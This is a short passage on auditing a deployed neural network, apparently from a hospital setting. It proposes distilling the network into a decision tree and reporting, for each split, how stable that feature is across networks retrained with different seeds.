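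Trees don't combine this way, so an auditor of a deployed network should distil that network first and report its tree as the main result. Beside each split, she can show how often the same feature appears in trees distilled from networks retrained with other seeds. When that figure is low, the tree can still be accurate for the deployed network, but the explanation may change the next time the hospital retrains the network.
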